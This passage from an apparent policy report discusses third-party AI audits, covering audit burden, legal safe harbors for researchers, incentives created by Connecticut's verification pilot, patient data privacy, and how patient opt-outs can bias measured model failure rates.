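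Audits take up the time of engineers who know the systems, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some of this burden is unavoidable. If audits are voluntary, only careful companies take it on, which is an argument for requiring audits of every company in the same position. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the burden by basing the requirement on risk. The same model might need an independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

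**Liability.** Researchers who test a model without permission can face legal threats or lose their accounts. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by the US government agency NTIA, records many calls for a "safe harbor" that would legally protect good-faith research. Brundage and colleagues support one for evaluators who follow accepted practices. Companies, in turn, worry that a critical report will be used against them in court. Brundage and colleagues reply that an audit can also show that a company took reasonable care. Connecticut's new pilot scheme lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. That should encourage companies to take part, but it also gives them a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

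People who give a hospital their data for treatment may not expect a technology company to run its product on that data. Listings offering UK Biobank data for sale show that people can reasonably worry about how their data will be used, even when researchers have signed agreements. NTIA recommends vetting researchers, limiting what data they can see and monitoring what they do, much as the Five Safes require.

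Letting patients opt out respects their wishes, but it can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 10% of patients opt out, and a model fails on 5% of them and on 1% of everyone else. The true failure rate is 1.4%, but the test will show 1%. The evaluator can't study the missing patients individually, but it can ask the data holder how many opted out in each age group and area and reweight the results. This corrects the estimate only if the patients who stayed resemble those who left in the same group.
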